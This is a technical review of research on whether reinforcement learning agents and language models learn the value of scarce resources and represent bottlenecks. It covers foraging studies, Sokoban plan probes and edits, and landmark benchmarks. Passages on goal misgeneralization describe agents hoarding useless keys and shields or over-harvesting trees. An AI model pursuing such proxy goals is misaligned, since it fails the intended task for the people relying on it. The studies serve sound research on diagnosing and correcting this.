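Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared how well model-free and model-based agents learn to forage. The model-free agents used PPO and R2D2, two widely used methods that learn directly from the rewards an agent's actions bring. The model-based agent, DreamerV2, also learns to predict what it will see and what reward it will receive next, and it trains on sequences of events that it predicts.

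The setting was a two-dimensional game with two patches that darkened as they ran down. Rewards decayed at the same rate as in the earlier experiment. The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart on the four maps, and each training episode used one map at random. The formula for the best leaving time gives about 24 steps at the shortest distance and about 40 at the longest.

DreamerV2 stayed in each patch for about the right time. The optimum fell within the middle half of its stays on at least three of the four maps, and when it erred, it usually stayed too long, as animals often do. PPO was far off, with the optimum outside the middle half of its stays on every map. On average, it stayed longest on the map where the optimal stay was shortest, and it took long, meandering routes between patches. R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

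Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, more than reward maximisation alone, drives efficient foraging. Their results fit that conclusion, but Wispinski and colleagues trained model-free agents that also adjusted to distance, which is evidence against any strong form of it. Those agents trained for 120 million steps, while the agents in the newer study trained for 1.5 million, and the settings of its three methods were not tuned. A model-free agent may need more experience, or better settings, to reach the same behaviour. Trips in the newer study also took only 3 to 9 steps. DreamerV2 could therefore practise the whole move from one patch to the other within the 15-step sequences it imagines during training, which would be too short for a 58-step trip.

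"Model-free" describes how an agent is trained and is a poor guide to what it learns. The theorems on world models apply to any sufficiently competent agent, including one never trained to predict anything.

Fonseca and colleagues also turned DreamerV2's imagined sequences back into pictures, which showed patches darkening and the layout of the map. When they projected 20,000 of the agent's internal states onto a plane, the states for rich patches lay apart from those for depleted ones, and the agent assigned the rich ones a higher value. This is not surprising, because the agent could see the patch's colour in the image it received. They did not test whether changing those states would change when the agent left a patch.

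### Keys that are no longer scarce

Both foraging studies tested agents at distances like those they had trained on. A harder test changes which resource is scarce. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this with a maze game in which an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were always twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key let the agent open one more chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so the number of chests became the limit and half the keys were useless.

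The agents did not adjust and routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed the reward they could still get. Occasionally, instead of opening chests, an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

The researchers say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this was easier to learn than the intended goal because an agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, so collecting keys gives more frequent feedback. We cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether it wants keys for their own sake or overestimates how many it will need. In either case, it does not value keys less when they become plentiful.

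The comparison is informative because the agent could still find its way through mazes and open chests. If it had wandered aimlessly in the new levels, it might have failed only because the levels looked unfamiliar.

### Shields without monsters

The shield game in *Goal Misgeneralization* produced a similar failure when a resource became useless partway through an episode. The agent moves on a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

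In the 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present. When these agents played for 200 steps, they often destroyed every monster and then kept gathering shields. They could see the whole grid and how many shields they held, so they did not need a reserve in case any monsters remained.

Training gave the agents points for apples and none for picking up shields, so in principle they had the information to tell what mattered. But during those first 25 steps, an agent that always preferred shields did about as well as one that preferred them only when monsters were around. The trained agents' behavior fell between these two strategies.

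Agents trained on longer episodes did not have this problem. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. The only difference was that their training included a time when shields were worth nothing, while the rules and rewards stayed the same.

### How much variety is enough?

The keys game can be used to measure how often training must include levels where chests are scarce instead of keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilt the game on a 13 by 13 grid. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of levels with more keys from 0 to 10 percent, then tested the agents on levels with many keys.

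With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents collected too many keys unless key-rich levels made up at least about 10 percent of the mix. The agents that scored badly carried more than three keys, although there were at most three chests to open and so little reason to carry more. The amount of variety needed differed between games. In one where a mouse looks for cheese that usually sits on a dish, separating the cheese from the dish in about 1 percent of levels was enough.

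The threshold for keys may be so high because training only weakly discourages unnecessary detours. The game uses a discount factor of 0.999, so a detour of 50 steps before opening any chest reduces the return by about 5 percent, unless the agent runs into the 128-step time limit. If only one level in a hundred has surplus keys, these detours lower the average return by about 0.05 percent.

The study proves a general version of this point for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If training stops once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible, an agent can keep a bad habit and still count as fully trained, as long as the levels that expose the habit make up a share of ε or less. For example, an agent within 1 percent of the optimum might fail completely on 1 percent of its levels.

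The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return that the agent gets there:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

A second program looks for levels where the agent has high regret and adds them to the training mix. If the agent wastes time on useless keys, levels with many keys have high regret, so the agent trains on more of them until it stops wasting time. The method is called minimax regret because the ideal agent minimises its regret in the worst possible mix of levels. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of this ideal is also within ε of the best return in any mix of levels from the same space, however rare those levels were originally.

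The researchers tried choosing the levels where the agent scored lowest in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. The program mostly found mazes in which walls blocked the way to the cheese, and the agent learned nothing from them. The agent's score in an impossible maze is low, but its regret is zero because no agent could have done better.

The results depend on how well the program can measure regret. The most advanced version keeps a collection of 4,096 levels and makes small edits to the useful ones, such as moving a wall or a key. When this version had the exact regret, the agents learned to stop overcollecting at every positive share of key-rich levels tested, down to one level in 100,000. To calculate the exact regret, the researchers had to solve each level separately by checking 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests.

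In most realistic tasks no such solver is available, so the program has to estimate the best possible return. The researchers used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a level as the estimate. With this estimate, the same method did worse in the keys game than ordinary training. Chests are rare in key-rich levels, so an agent seldom gets a high score there by luck. The estimate then stays too low, and the program fails to select the levels the agent most needs to practise.

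| Training in the keys game | Result in levels with many keys |
|---|---|
| Random mix, key-rich levels well below 10 percent | Agents overcollect keys |
| Random mix, about 10 percent key-rich levels | Agents mostly collect what they need |
| Level editing with exact regret, at least 0.001 percent key-rich levels | Agents mostly collect what they need |
| Level editing with estimated regret | Worse than a random mix |

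None of these methods changes the reward or gives the agent instructions about keys, so whatever the agent learns about the value of keys still counts as learning from success alone. However, the choice of levels does help the agent by focusing practice on its mistakes, and it helped considerably in the experiments with exact regret.

### Varied scarcity as the explanation

In these experiments, when an agent's need for a resource varied during training, it learned to value the resource by how much it needed it. Otherwise, it learned a fixed habit.

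The best evidence for this comes from comparisons within one game. Longer episodes changed how agents treated shields, and a larger share of key-rich levels changed how they treated keys, while the rules and rewards stayed the same. Comparing the foraging game with the key game would be less convincing because they differ in other ways. A depleted patch yields visibly less reward on every step, whereas fetching a useless key only wastes time, so foragers get much more frequent feedback about their mistakes.

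Transfer in the keys game also failed in the opposite direction. Agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did not get high returns in levels with few keys and many chests, although agents trained on any of the other mixes did.

Variation alone is not enough, though. In the study by Fonseca and colleagues, the PPO agent trained on all four distances but still stayed longest where it should have left soonest. An agent also has to learn the task well enough for differences in scarcity to affect its choices, and those differences have to affect its return. A forager that always stays for the same length of time loses so little return that a short or badly tuned training run may never correct it.

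The successful agents may also have learned less than their results suggest. Wispinski's foragers faced distances between 6 and 12 metres after training on 5 to 12, and the agents that stopped collecting shields had already experienced the absence of monsters. These agents learned the right response to several levels of scarcity, but a large enough set of stored habits would also allow that, so the results do not show that an agent can work out the value of a resource in conditions it has never met. When tests of keys and shields went outside the training conditions, the agents failed.

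This evidence supports the prediction that rewarding success alone can produce sensitivity to scarcity, but only under a strong condition. It gives much less support to the idea that agents learn a general procedure for finding what is scarce. A fair way to test that idea would be to train an agent on several ratios of keys to chests and then test it on a ratio outside that range, or to train foragers at varied distances and then double the speed at which patches decay. An agent that had learned only how dark a patch should become before it leaves, for each distance, would leave at the wrong time, because the best shade also depends on the speed of decay.

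### Scarcity that the agent creates

In all these games, the researchers decided how scarcity varied. In another experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent brought about the shortage itself. It lives on a 10 by 10 grid with up to 10 trees and earns a point for each one it chops down. New trees appear more often when many are still standing. With n trees on the grid, the chance of a new one at each step is

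0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

or one in a million if that is larger. With six trees standing, a new one appears on about a quarter of steps. With one tree, the figure is about 9 percent, and with none it is one step in a million. The agent learns continuously and the world never resets, so it has to live with the consequences of its actions.

Early in training, the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually 10 trees. Its reward rose as it learned to chop, and at that stage faster chopping was always better. It then kept chopping when only a few trees were left, and most of the 256 parallel copies of its world lost all their trees. After that, the agent earned almost no reward for a long time.

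The agent eventually recovered. It first learned to leave the last one to three trees alone, which allowed the forest to grow back. By the end of training, it showed almost no interest in trees when there were six or fewer and a strong interest when there were seven or more. Most worlds then held six to nine trees. The researchers show one run in detail and report the same pattern in others.

This is one of the clearest cases of an agent learning to treat a resource according to its supply. The agent came to give up an immediate point whenever trees were scarce, although nobody told it to conserve them or penalised it for chopping too many. But like the other agents, it learned this only after experiencing the shortage. It could still learn at that stage because trees had a tiny chance of regrowing on bare ground. With 256 empty worlds running at once, a tree appeared somewhere about once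 every 4,000 steps, which gave the agent an occasional opportunity to try something else. When the researchers set the chance of regrowth to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and the forest never regrew.

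## Do game-playing networks represent chokepoints internally?

Behaviour is weak evidence that an agent represents bottlenecks, because an agent walking between rooms passes through the doorway whether or not its network represents the doorway as special. Researchers therefore have to look at activations, as they did with the foraging agents' memory units. The most detailed study of this kind found that the Sokoban agent's network plans routes, which is close to representing bottlenecks but not the same thing.

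### What makes a doorway a bottleneck

In a simple example, an agent can move up, down, left or right through two square rooms of nine cells each, joined by a single doorway cell in the middle of the wall between them. The 18 room cells form 153 pairs. In 81 of these (9 × 9), or 53 percent, the cells lie in different rooms, so every path between them passes through the doorway. No shortest path between two cells in the same room uses it, so the doorway's betweenness is 81 if each pair counts once. A corner cell on the side of either room farthest from the doorway has a betweenness of about 1.3.

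The cell next to the doorway in each room scores higher than the doorway itself, at 85. It lies on every route from the other 8 cells of its room to the 10 cells outside, which makes 80 pairs, and its share of the routes within the room adds 5. Betweenness is therefore high along a short passage of three cells, and a network that represented betweenness should show high values on all three.

Now suppose the wall has two doorways, one at the top and one at the bottom. Each scores 40.5, and the agent can avoid either one by using the other. A doorway cell looks much the same in both buildings, but its score depends on whether there is another way round. A network can therefore represent the score only by accounting for routes the agent is not using.

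### Algorithms that look for bottlenecks

Klissarov and colleagues trace the algorithms that search for bottlenecks from a 2001 method by McGovern and Barto, which compares successful attempts at a task with failed ones. It gives each state s a score called diverse density:

DD(s) = ∏ P(s ∈ τ⁺) × ∏ (1 − P(s ∈ τ⁻))

The first product runs over the successful attempts τ⁺ and the second over the failed attempts τ⁻. P is the share of an attempt's steps that the agent spent in s. States that appear in successful attempts but not in failed ones score high, and those above a threshold become subgoals. The agent then learns a separate policy for reaching each subgoal.

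Later methods did not need to sort attempts into successes and failures. Stolle and Precup looked for states that an agent often visits while solving many different tasks. Menache and colleagues treated the chances of moving between states like the capacities of pipes, and looked for the smallest cut that separates the start from the goal. In the two-room building, that cut falls at the doorway. Şimşek and Barto used betweenness, weighting each pair of states by the reward an agent can expect on the way from one to the other. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), their rule counts a state as a good subgoal if its betweenness is well above that of every other state within a chosen number of steps.

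These subgoals can help an agent reach places that it would rarely find by wandering, and the same doorway is useful for many goals. But most of the methods need an explicit graph of the states, which is impractical in large worlds. Some also require the agent to solve the task several times before it can look for bottlenecks.

The long history of such methods is poor evidence that ordinary agents never learn about bottlenecks. Researchers use the methods mainly to speed up learning, so their usefulness suggests that ordinary agents lack this knowledge early in training, but it doesn't show whether they still lack it once they have mastered the task. An agent can also behave optimally without explicit subgoals because, as Klissarov and colleagues note, single-step actions are always enough to express an optimal policy.

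There is also a reason ordinary training might not teach a network to represent bottlenecks. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) points out that methods for detecting bottlenecks can select states that are not critical to success, because an agent that goes wrong there can retrace its path. At a doorway, for example, a wrong step wastes two moves, one out and one back. Training that rewards success should push a network more strongly to represent places where mistakes are permanent, which are common in Sokoban.

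### The Sokoban agent's plans

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board with walls. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3 percent of new levels.

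Its network has three layers of memory, each laid out like the board with 32 numbers for every square. It updates this memory three times before each move, and the researchers call each update a tick. They guessed that any plan would be stored square by square, and they probed for two concepts:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and if so from which direction;
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and if so in which direction.

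Each concept has five possible values: the four directions and "never". The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so an accurate probe is decoding a prediction of the agent's future behavior.

The simplest probe received only the 32 numbers for one square. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. They combine how often a probe is right when it predicts a direction with the share of true cases it finds. The ranges cover the four directions, and the memory scores come from the second layer.

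| What the probe reads | Agent's future steps | Future box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, one square | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Raw board, one square | 0 to 0.23 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Memory, 3 by 3 patch | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Raw board, 3 by 3 patch | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.40 to 0.42 |

A wider view helps the probes on the raw board much more than the probes on memory, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the whole memory to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead, but these beat their baseline only modestly. The plan is thus more like a set of directions attached to squares than an ordered list of moves.

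The researchers drew the decoded arrows after each tick and watched plans form. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, and other routes replaced unworkable ones. In one level, the plan first sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target, but within a few ticks a longer route replaced this one. In another level, arrows led from two boxes to the same target, the only target one of them could reach. The other box's arrows then shifted to a different target, which is a small case of allocating a scarce resource.

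The researchers also changed some levels partway through. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan switched to the shortcut in three examples and kept the longer route in two. They built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

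*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar process in the weights of a Sokoban network. Different parts of the network's memory represent pushing a box in different directions, and the connections between them extend a path from square to square. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative path can emerge.

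### Changing the plan changes the behaviour

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and another 200 where the agent could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. The researchers then edited its memory by adding the direction in activation space that their probe associated with "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors from untrained, random probes.

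| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Same edit, random probe | Box takes the long route | Same edit, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random edits varied widely, but the trained edits did better in every layer. This is strong evidence that the agent's plans guide its behaviour, even though it was not trained to plan.

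The researchers saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well they could decode its plans and how many more levels it solved when they made it stand still for five steps before moving, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The two measures rose together. Most of the plan representation formed early in training, with small improvements later. The ability to use the extra ticks to make the plans more accurate also emerged early.

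The benefit of thinking time depends on the network's design. A version with nine layers and one tick per move solved an extra 5.3 percent of medium-difficulty levels when it had five thinking steps, while a version with one layer and nine ticks gained only 0.8 percent. Bush and colleagues found signs of similar planning in an agent without memory, whose plans developed from layer to layer. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

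### Is a planned route a represented bottleneck?

An agent can plan around obstacles without representing bottlenecks. The arrows mark squares that the agent intends to use, so a square in the middle of an open floor and the only entrance to a corridor get the same kind of arrow if the route crosses both. Whether a square is a bottleneck depends on what other routes the agent could have taken, and neither of the probed concepts includes that information.

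One set of levels comes close to testing this directly. Each level has a dead-end corridor with a box and a target at the far end and another target on the entrance square. The agent starts beside a second box that it can push onto the entrance target. That earns a point immediately but seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. With corridors of length 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking time. It needed two thinking steps to reach that rate at length 10 and three at length 14.

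If the network had a ready-made marker for "only way in", the corridor's length should matter less. The decoded plans suggest a different process, in which a path grows backward from the far box and the agent's next move changes once the path reaches the entrance. But a network that worked out chokepoints gradually might also need longer for long corridors, so the timing alone does not show whether the network represents chokepoints.

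The researchers then intervened in 200 similar levels, none of which the agent solved without thinking time. At the entrance square, they added the vector that represents the agent stepping onto that square. This let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, and the intervention worked especially well in the second layer. The agent apparently keeps the entrance clear because it represents that it will need to walk there.

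When a corridor has one entrance, an agent only needs to know its planned path to keep that entrance clear. If the corridor had a second entrance, blocking the first would do no harm. An agent that relied only on its planned path might still keep the first entrance clear, at least until its plan changed, while an agent that represented the bottleneck would have no reason to. The published corridor levels all have one entrance, so they cannot be used to tell these two kinds of agent apart.

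### Rooms in learned representations

Some learned representations do contain information about how rooms connect. The successor representation records, for each state, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state, with later visits counting for less:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

Here T is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the agent's policy, γ is the discount factor, and I counts the visit to the current state. Two cells in the same room have similar rows in M because an agent tends to visit the same places from either one. Cells on opposite sides of a wall can have very different rows even when they are close together.

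The eigenvectors of M show this structure. They are patterns across states that M rescales but does not otherwise change. For an agent moving at random in the two-room building, one eigenvector is positive throughout one room, negative throughout the other and zero at the doorway. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) describes methods that use such eigenvectors to search for bottlenecks.

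Methods based on eigenvectors do not always find doorways first. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used eigenvectors of a closely related matrix to generate skills in a building with four rooms, and only the fifth skill ended at the entrance to a doorway. The skills generated this way were often more useful than ones aimed at bottlenecks. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) showed that an agent can learn the matrix from experience, using 1,000 episodes of random movement in a rooms environment, and extended the approach to images from Atari games.

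The nearest thing to a betweenness probe is in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It trained a representation in which the distance between two states reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other, and scored each state by

cent(s) = 1 / Σ dist(s, s′)

where the sum runs over the other states s′. The states selected this way were mostly ones that many paths pass through. With an older type of representation, some of the selected states lay away from the main routes. But this score measures how near a state is to everything else, which can differ from betweenness. The middle of a large open room is near everything, and an agent can easily walk around it.

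In all of this work, researchers designed the learning objective to capture how states connect, then did the final calculation themselves. The results show that a network can hold the information needed to find a doorway, but an agent trained only to succeed may learn a different representation.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent with less help, which has a single goal state and receives no reward from its environment. It learns similar vectors for states it tends to visit soon after one another, and it moves towards states whose vectors resemble the goal's. In a building with four rooms, the vectors for states in the same room clustered together, even when the researchers gave the agent an imaginary goal it could never reach.

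They also edited this representation. When they made the vectors for a patch of one room match the goal's, the agent often took a detour there, even on trips where it reached the real goal. When they gave all the states in one room the opposite of the goal's vector, the agent avoided that room and found other paths.

The mechanism does not require a neural network, since a version that stored its vectors in a simple table also explored well. When the researchers replaced the vectors with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. They attribute the exploration to the compact vectors, which cannot store every relationship separately.

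These experiments concern whole rooms. Clusters that follow the walls suggest that the vectors change quickly at doorways, but this would need to be measured, and even a sharp change is not a marker for a bottleneck. The agent was also trained to learn which states follow which, and grouping states by room is close to that task.

### Objectives and wealth in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which defeated the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, is a much larger test case. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks on the memory of the agent controlling each character to predict later events, including which enemy building the character would help destroy and which part of the map it would reach. These predictions did not influence the agent's training.

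The probes found information about objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Across 1,000 games, predictions of the team's own objectives reached peak accuracy by about version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving through version 56,000, the last one tested. In one game against the champions, the probes predicted an attack on a tower, then stopped predicting it after an enemy character arrived to defend the tower.

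Like an arrow in Sokoban, a predicted attack records what the agent is likely to do. In Dota 2, a team has to destroy the outer tower on a path before it can damage the next one, but three paths lead to the enemy base, so the team can avoid any one outer tower. Training also rewarded the agent for destroying towers, which directly encouraged it to keep track of them. The study includes no interventions and no comparison with probes on the raw game data, so the small networks may have computed some of the predictions from simpler facts in memory.

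Raiman and colleagues also trained a probe for wealth. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the probe predicted where a character would rank among the five members of its team in total resources collected by the end of the game. A separate, hand-written program used the prediction to decide who should buy items for the team. Raiman and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the probe. Allies' current gold was already among the agent's roughly 16,000 inputs, so finding it in the agent's memory would mean little. Even an accurate forecast of wealth would not show that the network assigns gold a higher value when it is scarce.

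### An experiment that would test for bottlenecks

No published study appears to probe a standard trained agent for betweenness. Such a study could start by training an agent in thousands of randomly generated buildings, with reward only for reaching a goal. Some buildings would have one doorway between two areas and others would have several. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a partial template. It studied navigation agents in mazes where a shortcut was sometimes open, tested frozen copies from the same 50 starting positions, and analysed the activity in their memory layer.

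The crucial test would use pairs of buildings that differ only in whether a second doorway, some distance from the first, is open. The agent would know the full layout and have the same start, goal and best route in both. A probe that detects bottlenecks should score the first doorway higher when the second is closed, while one that only recognises doorways or reads the agent's current plan should score it the same in both buildings. The test would still need the usual controls, including probes on the raw map and on an untrained network.

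The researchers should also probe for whether every route from the agent to its current goal passes through a given cell, which is a more practical quantity than betweenness. Betweenness averages over all pairs of places, and an agent rarely needs that average. If the agent and its goal are both in the left-hand room, the doorway still has a betweenness of 81 but makes no difference to the task. A network might represent only which cells are unavoidable on the current trip.

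As an intervention, researchers could offer the agent a small reward for pushing a box into the first doorway while it still has to reach the other room. The agent should refuse if that doorway is the only way through and accept if there is another. The researchers could then copy the activations that seem to encode this difference from one building into the other. If the agent then protected a doorway it did not need, or blocked the only one it had, that would be good evidence that it uses a representation of the bottleneck. Researchers could test transfer with larger buildings and new kinds of goals.

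A simpler version could use the existing Sokoban agent. Researchers could add a second entrance to the corridor levels to see whether the agent stops protecting the first. They could also probe the agent after each thinking step to see whether it works out that an entrance is unavoidable only when a plan depends on it.

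## Can language models identify the steps that every plan must pass through?

Language models can answer questions, so researchers can test them for knowledge of bottlenecks more directly than they can test a game-playing agent. A researcher can describe a problem in words and ask the model to name a landmark, which is something that every plan must include. Landmarks suit this test because they are formally defined and a program can check the answers.

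### Landmarks in a small problem

A planning task consists of facts that may be true or false, actions, an initial state and a goal. A state s is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), a set add(a) of facts that it makes true, and a set del(a) of facts that it makes false. The agent can take the action when all of pre(a) holds, and the new state is then

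s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where the backslash means "without". A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where every goal fact holds. Since a landmark is a fact that holds at some point in every plan, facts in the initial state and the goal are landmarks trivially, and only the others tell a planner anything.

Suppose a truck is at a garage, a parcel is at a depot, and the goal is to get the parcel to a shop. Every plan has to bring the truck to the depot and put the parcel inside it, so "truck at depot" and "parcel in truck" are landmarks. If a second truck could do the job, neither fact about the first truck is a landmark any more, because a plan could use the second truck instead.

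Landmarks help planners because they split a long search into short ones. If each state offers b choices and the goal is d steps away, a search without guidance may take on the order of b^d steps. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) notes that, in the best case, k evenly spaced landmarks can replace this with k searches of about b^(d/k) steps each. With 3 choices per state and a goal 12 steps away, four searches of about 27 steps each replace one of about 531,441 steps. But reaching one landmark can make a later one unreachable, so a planner that works this way needs a fallback, such as searching for the final goal directly.

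### How planners find them

A planner can test whether a fact is a landmark by forbidding every action that makes it true. If the goal then becomes unreachable, the fact is a landmark. Checking this is hard because it is itself a planning problem. With n facts there can be up to 2ⁿ states, so 30 facts allow more than a billion. Testing for landmarks is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method is both efficient and correct in every case.

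Classical planners, the programs that solve such tasks by search, get around this with a relaxation that ignores del(a), so that a fact stays true once it becomes true. The planner starts with the initial facts, adds everything that the available actions could make true, and repeats this until nothing new appears, which takes at most n rounds. Every real plan also works in the relaxed problem, because nothing it depends on ever becomes false. So if the planner cannot reach the goal in the relaxed problem without some fact, every real plan needs that fact too. Every fact the method identifies is therefore a landmark, but it can miss some landmarks.

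For example, suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. A robot hand can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. This problem has five non-trivial landmarks. The top of A must become clear, the hand must hold each of the three blocks at some point, and C must stand on the table because it is at the bottom of the final tower.

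The relaxed method finds the first four but misses the last. In the relaxed problem, lifting C clears the top of A, yet the hand still counts as empty and the top of C still counts as clear. The planner can then put B on C and A on B while C is still in the air.

### Recognising a landmark and naming one

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on seven skills that planning programs use, including recognising landmarks. The questions are written in ordinary English and cover problems from 13 domains, including block stacking, deliveries and ferries. The model either says whether a given fact is a landmark or picks the landmark from four options. To find the right answers, the researchers used a method that detects some of the landmarks, along with large collections of plans, which let them rule out any fact missing from at least one plan.

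The same group's harder test, *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), requires the model to name a landmark itself or answer that there are no non-trivial ones. Several answers may be correct, so the researchers run an exact check on any answer for which they have no stored verdict. They add a marker to the problem that means "this fact has not yet been true", let every action that makes the fact true erase the marker, and require the marker to remain at the end of the plan. If a planner can still solve the problem, the fact is not a landmark.

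The scores below, in percent, are from models released in 2024.

| Model | Yes or no | Four options | Naming a landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 77 | 68 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83 | 65 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 79 | 29 |
| o1-mini | 92 | 83 | 38 |
| o1-preview | 98 | 96 | 56 |

Most of these models recognised landmarks well but had trouble naming them. Some of their correct answers described bottlenecks sensibly. In a grid world with locked doors, GPT-4o usually answered that the agent must hold a key. In the delivery problems, another model recognised that a parcel must be in a truck in the destination city before it can arrive.

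In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel and colleagues allowed most models only 1,000 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for checking alternatives. OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B was allowed 4,000 and scored 49 percent. No frontier model of 2026 appears to have a published score on the test, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

A small model can learn to recognise landmarks in new domains when trained directly on that skill. Kokel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all seven skills in eight of the domains and tested it on the other five. Its score rose from 20 to 92 percent on landmark questions with four options and from 44 to 72 percent on yes-or-no questions.

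### Does the ability grow with model size?

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the 1,040 questions of *ACPBench Hard* to study whether planning is one ability or several. They tested open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite families. The models answered directly, reasoned step by step before answering, or worked as agents that could keep notes in files.

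The researchers analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where θ is ability, b is difficulty and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The version that best balanced fit and simplicity has two abilities and multiplies the chances:

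p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90 percent chance of success on one and a 20 percent chance on the other answers correctly 18 percent of the time.

θ₁ matters most for questions about single steps, such as what an action changes or where a proposed plan first breaks down. θ₂ matters most for questions about the whole problem, such as which facts can never become true and which must. Huang and colleagues call these abilities operational reasoning and structural enumeration, but "local" and "structural" will do here.

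Local ability rose by 4.34 for each unit of the logarithm of the parameter count, while structural ability rose by only 0.07. Step-by-step reasoning raised local ability by 1.81 and lowered structural ability by 0.39, and the agent setup widened the gap between the two. If model size and longer reasoning really leave structural ability unchanged, this would count against the prediction that awareness of bottlenecks grows with general capability.

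However, larger models can be much better at naming landmarks even when their structural ability is flat, because the statistical model can attribute the improvement to local ability. Landmark questions have an average difficulty of b₁ = −0.71 for local ability and b₂ = 0.64 for structural ability. A model with a value of 0 for both abilities would answer a question of average difficulty correctly about 23 percent of the time. With unlimited local ability and the same structural ability, it would reach 35 percent. Actual scores varied even more. With step-by-step reasoning, landmark accuracy averaged 29 percent across all the models, but the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reached 54 percent and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reached 58.

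The hardest structural task, identifying an action that can never become possible, also contributes little to the estimate of structural ability. Models answered only 2.9 percent of these questions correctly, and scores so close to zero do little to separate strong models from weak ones. The fitted model also doesn't separate the abilities cleanly. Listing the actions that are possible right now should be a local task, but it requires more structural ability than naming a landmark does.

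### Finding the answer or judging it

Huang and colleagues also compared question formats. Averaged over models and ways of answering, landmark accuracy was 24.5 percent when the model had to produce a landmark, and about 52 percentage points higher when it either answered yes-or-no questions or chose from four options. They attribute the gap to difficulty finding candidate landmarks, which the easier formats supply.

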